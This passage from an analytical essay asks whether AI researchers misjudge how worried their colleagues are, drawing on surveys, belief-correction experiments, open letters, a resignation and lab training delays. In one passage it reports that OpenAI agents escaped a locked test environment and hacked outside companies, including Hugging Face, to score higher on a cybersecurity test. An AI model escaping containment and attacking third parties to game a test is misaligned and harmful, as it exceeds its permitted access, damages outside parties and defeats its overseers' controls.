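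Money would have pushed them the same way. Transformer reports that American federal funding agencies have little interest in alignment research. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary, and academics can't afford to train frontier models. The number of applicants has recently risen sharply, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. This suggests that fear of looking foolish no longer keeps many young people out, but it doesn't show which cause mattered more either, because the field's acceptance, funding and jobs all grew together.

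The former OpenAI employee who described the review process said it "definitely shapes" which projects people are willing to take on, because nobody wants to put months into a paper they may not be allowed to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Commercial interest is enough to explain this difference, even if nobody misjudges what their colleagues think. But the difference could lead researchers outside the company to misjudge what people inside it think, since they see optimism from the company more easily than doubts.

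The amount of safety research also looks small compared with what researchers say they want. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that only about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, although the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period.

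Both figures are documented, but silence has not been shown to explain the gap between them. Someone who wants more than 2% might be satisfied with 4%. Researchers may also want society to pay for safety work while preferring to work on something else. Companies fund research that improves their products, which would keep the share low even if everyone spoke freely. Pluralistic ignorance would also contribute if researchers underestimated how many colleagues wanted more safety work, but nobody seems to have asked them to estimate that number.

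The old stigma probably helped split the field. Worried researchers built their own non-profits, training programmes and online forums, with money from a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI since January 2024. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Slow publishing is another reason for the split. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

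Whatever caused it, the split may mislead each side about how common worry is. A mainstream researcher who rarely meets worried colleagues at conferences could think there are few of them, while a safety researcher in Berkeley, whose friends and flatmates all work on the problem, could think nearly everyone is worried. This is also an inference, and the 2022 survey of language researchers gives it little support, since respondents guessed accurately, on average, how many of their peers thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

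### What officials hear

Officials who can't judge the technical arguments have to go by how the experts behave, and calm experts reassure them. The 2009 panel hoped for this effect when it suggested telling the public why scientists were comfortable. The evidence that officials have reasoned this way about AI is second-hand and comes from campaigners. Soares says several elected officials have told him, in effect, that if people at the labs really believed in the danger, they would be asking governments to shut everyone down. One of the writers who called on lab staff to speak out reports that politicians who hear about the risk of extinction ask whether the experts support stopping or just want more money for their own projects.

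These officials had heard the warnings but doubted them because the experts' requests seemed too small for the danger they described. By that reasoning, a lab scientist who says that AI might kill everyone and then asks for a research grant may reassure an official more than a scientist who says nothing. The anonymous *Plan 1 and Plan 2* complains that many people are reluctant to say publicly that stopping would be good, even by signing a statement about superintelligence.

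Even so, officials have many other reasons not to restrain AI. Senator Ted Cruz argued that regulation would put the United States behind China. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President J.D. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. More candor from researchers would not remove that worry, which some candid researchers share. At Soares's dinner, the experts' caution had not reassured the official, but it left the experts mistakenly thinking that they still had to be careful.

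## What happened when researchers voiced their fears together

If mistaken beliefs about colleagues keep worried researchers at routine work, correcting those beliefs should change what the researchers do. Psychologists and economists have run this third part of the test on other groups, correcting the beliefs of randomly chosen people. In AI there have only been public statements, which came out around the same time as new models, accidents and share sales that could also have changed people's behaviour.

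### Experiments that corrected the belief

The clearest success comes from an experiment in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020 by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott. They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from nearby neighbourhoods. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but nearly three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The experimenters told a random half of the men the true figure for their own group, then offered every man a choice between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not.

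Three to five months later, 16% of the men who had heard the figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. They were also more likely to report that their wives had interviewed for one (6% compared with 1%). The share of wives who had a job outside the home did not differ significantly between the groups.

The correction increased sign-ups but left most of the gap between opinion and action. Without it, support for women working was 87% and sign-ups were 23%, a gap of 64 percentage points. The correction closed nine of those points, or about a seventh of the gap. Some wives will not have wanted a job, so the gap should not be expected to close completely. Still, something other than misjudging their neighbours was holding most of these men back.

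Other studies of student drinking found weaker effects than Schroeder and Prentice's Princeton experiment. Many American colleges tried to correct students' beliefs more cheaply, with posters and advertisements about how much their peers really drank. In 2003 Henry Wechsler and colleagues compared 37 colleges that had run such campaigns with 61 that had not, and found no sign that the campaigns reduced drinking. A 2015 Cochrane review of 70 trials, most of which gave students some kind of feedback about their peers, concluded that the effects were too small to matter in practice. The climate study by Geiger and colleagues also had discouraging results.

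Correcting people's beliefs about their peers can even backfire. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they thought would. They told a random subset the real share who planned to. Students in this group who had underestimated the share became less likely to march, apparently because they thought the march could succeed without them. Similarly, a worried AI researcher who learns that half the lab is worried might feel relieved and go back to work.

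The Saudi men already held the view in question, learned what neighbours in the same room thought, and could act on their view by filling in a form. Resigning from a frontier lab is much harder than that, but raising a concern at a meeting or asking for a transfer to a safety team may not be. Correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues should affect those smaller steps first.

### One sentence in 2023, a ban in 2025

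The first big attempt to get the field to act together came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first few hundred signers included Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of this concern, and they largely succeeded. Afterwards, anyone who felt foolish mentioning extinction could point to a list that included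 some of the most eminent people in the field.

The sentence did not require its signers to do anything, however, and did not show what share of the field agreed. Governments responded more visibly than researchers did. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test models. OpenAI announced a new alignment team in July and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, but dissolved the team less than a year later. All three companies went on to release more capable models. When AI Impacts surveyed the wider field that October, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance was lower than the year before.

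Some signers carried on because they saw little use in a pause, not because of colleagues or competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

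In its next statement, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, though not the heads of the leading labs. In a poll of 2,000 American adults released with the statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

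The labs carried on training models. The list of signatures was also poorly designed for correcting what lab staff believe about one another, because an engineer reading it would learn much more about celebrities' views than about those of close colleagues. It also undercounted people who sympathized, as Carlsmith's hesitation over signing showed.

### The letter from inside the labs

In 2026 lab employees began to organise. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter about military uses of AI, in which staff accused the US Department of War of playing each company off against the others. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. This is a clear argument for common knowledge, though the letter was about surveillance and weapons policy, not extinction.

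The July letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), did concern losing control of AI. In it, lab employees warned that automating AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They said that society might need "the option to buy time" but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

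The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

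All of this made it easier for lab staff to see where their colleagues stood, but only on a mild proposition. The list showed that 1,386 named employees wanted the tools to exist. People can want such tools as a precaution, so the list did not show how many signers expected a catastrophe, or would stop work if their rivals did. Signing also took little courage, at least at the companies whose leaders had signed. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a day after the letter's publication, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

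Mowshowitz is on record as changing his beliefs about what others thought because of the letter. He thought its content should ideally be uncontroversial, but the number of people willing to sign it raised his hopes of survival. However, he is an outside commentator, and nobody has published before-and-after estimates from people inside the labs.

The signature counts give a rough idea of how many people were waiting for others to go first. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 names on the day of publication, which is 82% of the eventual 1,386. Most signers therefore joined before they could have read about the letter in the news, although the colleagues who recruited them may have told them who else had signed. After the letter appeared with more than a thousand names, only another 252 people signed. If hundreds of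 employees had been silently waiting to see that others had signed, the number should have risen faster, unless the organisers stopped collecting signatures.

The letter's own effect is hard to isolate because one lab had already paused model training, at least briefly, after an accident that came before a thousand colleagues signed. Axios reported that on 21 July, a week before the letter's publication, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause the training.

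### One resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September gave researchers a different kind of signal, because it cost him his equity. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was 27, had worked on training models for three years and was leaving the industry.

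Coxon thought the labs' safety work was real but too weak for the race they were in. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He wanted the labs to coordinate and thought even a temporary pause on improving capabilities might be necessary. He also asked other researchers whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

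People had quit labs with similar warnings before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport explains that the replies to Coxon's resignation shocked him more than the resignation itself. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still leading alignment science at Anthropic, and added that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks supported parts of Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

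In Kinateder and Warren's laboratory, most people left when the person beside them walked out. No wave of resignations seems to have followed Coxon's departure, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. The comparison is unfair in one important respect, because an engineer who leaves Anthropic, unlike someone who leaves a burning building, is no safer afterward and has less say over the risk from AI.

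Hubinger, Marks and Benton could agree openly and stay, a choice the people in the laboratory did not have. For them, at least, continuing routine work did not depend on silence.

### What changed in the work

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the first of two essays calling for the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and he asked for coordination among democratic countries and then with China. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He did not mention learning that his colleagues were more worried than he had thought. A chief executive has reasons not to say that his staff pressured him into acting, but his explanation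 is plausible because both developments were real and recent.

Staff seem to have kept up the pressure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Several employees of frontier AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's view that concern rises with seniority. One side may be misjudging the other, or executives may be just as frightened as their staff but make different decisions.

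On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The main step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable.

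The transfers may be the most important of these changes for a worried engineer, because they are the largest known shift of people from capabilities to safety in this period. But the company decided to make them, and it isn't public how many of those people had asked to move. Nobody appears to have counted how many lab staff have turned down a project, either.

The delays look much smaller in forecasters' models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delays' effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock made separate estimates with that group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), so the two sets of figures are not independent.

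| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

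On the first estimate, a 42-day delay gains only about 5% to 7% of its length, or two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods also have a fairly weak effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but none of these measures would gain nearly that much time.

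Critics attacked the announcement on two grounds. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. The Tech Trenches blogger, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, doubts that outsiders can check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The blogger still believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the essay and the November reports of staff unrest.

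Anthropic's other work did not slow noticeably. It released new models in September and November. METR, a non-profit that had reviewed the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI also took steps, though less concrete ones. It told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

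### How the explanations fare

If pluralistic ignorance was why worried researchers kept working as usual, they should have changed course once they saw how many colleagues shared their worry. After July, lab staff could see that many did, but they mostly changed only what they said. This is evidence against the explanation, but it would be stronger if anyone had measured how worried staff believed their colleagues were. If staff already had a fair idea, as the language researchers did in 2022, the letter didn't correct a mistake, so their response to it can't show what a correction would do.

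It also did not correct researchers' beliefs about whether their peers would stop working, which would have been the most useful beliefs to correct. The Anthropic employee whose decision to stay depended on what people at rival labs would do could not learn that from a list of people who want the government to develop tools. Nobody has circulated a pledge to stop work that takes effect only once, say, half the technical staff of every frontier lab have signed it. If enough researchers quickly signed one, that would be strong evidence that they had been misjudging one another's willingness to stop.

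Grace's account fits the order of events better. The field went from one cautious sentence to a request for tools, then to an alignment lead saying in public that his company had no plan, and then to a delayed training run, with each step a little bolder than the last. The October 2025 call for a ban breaks the pattern, though mostly outsiders signed it. Concern could also have grown because the evidence did, without anyone becoming less embarrassed.

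The pace of events is less encouraging for Grace. Molecular biology had a pause that everyone observed about three years after Pollack phoned Berg, whereas AI had a six-week delay at one company three and a half years after the extinction statement.

The race explanation fits the record most easily. It predicts that people will admit the danger, keep working and ask someone to restrain everybody at once, which is close to a summary of the July letter. Gao's comment is almost a statement of the theory. But those requests fit an assurance game just as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because being able to check on rivals would help in both.

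Neither game easily explains Anthropic's delay, because in the two-lab example pausing alone was always the worst result. Six weeks may set a lab back too little to count as pausing, though Amodei disagrees, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Or acting first may have been a useful signal to rivals, customers or lawmakers. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though index funds were also having to buy them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Dropping that condition is slight evidence that a lab can act without assurance that others will follow, at least when the step is small.

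Competition is only one of Amodei's reasons for going on. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and for two reasons that would remain even if every rival stopped: the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

Those who think most researchers are not very worried can point to the people who didn't sign. The labs employ many thousands of people, and the July letter's signers asked for very little. Some who didn't sign will distrust the US government or never sign petitions, but a good many may see no emergency.

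This evidence covers about four months since the July letter and three since Coxon left. At a similar point in the Saudi experiment, more wives were applying for jobs, but the number who had one had barely risen. Transfers within a lab may be a similar early step, and if so, it is too early to expect the larger changes.

### When alarm itself spreads

Sudden agreement may be misleading, because people can imitate each other's alarm just as they can imitate each other's calm. Kuran, the economist who explained revolutions, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one version of this an availability cascade. When people hear a claim repeatedly, examples come to mind easily and the claim seems more plausible. They then repeat it, making it more familiar to others. Doubters start to keep quiet because disputing the danger looks callous or ignorant, so the agreement appears wider than it is.

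Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Sharma's warning in February reached about a million views. Coxon's eventually passed 142 million, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. The evidence of danger had grown in the seven months between them, but hardly a hundredfold. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks people had been raising the alarm for years with little effect, until the Hugging Face attack and a run of mathematical breakthroughs made others more receptive. Americans had also turned against the industry for other reasons. In polls that Lichtenberg cites, 64% opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about electricity bills.

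Few insiders spoke. Most of those 142 million views trace back to one person who quit, and the best-known confirmation came from three safety researchers at the same company. Someone who saw the story twenty times in a week could easily feel that the whole industry had admitted to these fears.

A cascade explains less about the researchers themselves. Goedecke points out that people in the AI safety world have written about extinction since the mid-2000s, long before it was popular or profitable. Amodei gave his 25% estimate the year before Coxon quit, and the July letter had nearly all its signatures six weeks before the resignation. A cascade in September can't have caused any of that, though it may have affected what lab staff have said since.

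Speaking out together may also have made it harder to dissent. An engineer at Anthropic who thinks the danger is exaggerated now has to say so after the alignment lead and the chief executive have both publicly called for caution. Mowshowitz describes a mild case of similar pressure in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates might cite such a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. He thinks the effects of Amodei's request are usually good, but has some reservations about it.

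An anonymous poll of lab staff could also detect this error, because after a cascade of alarm, staff would probably overestimate how many of their colleagues are worried.
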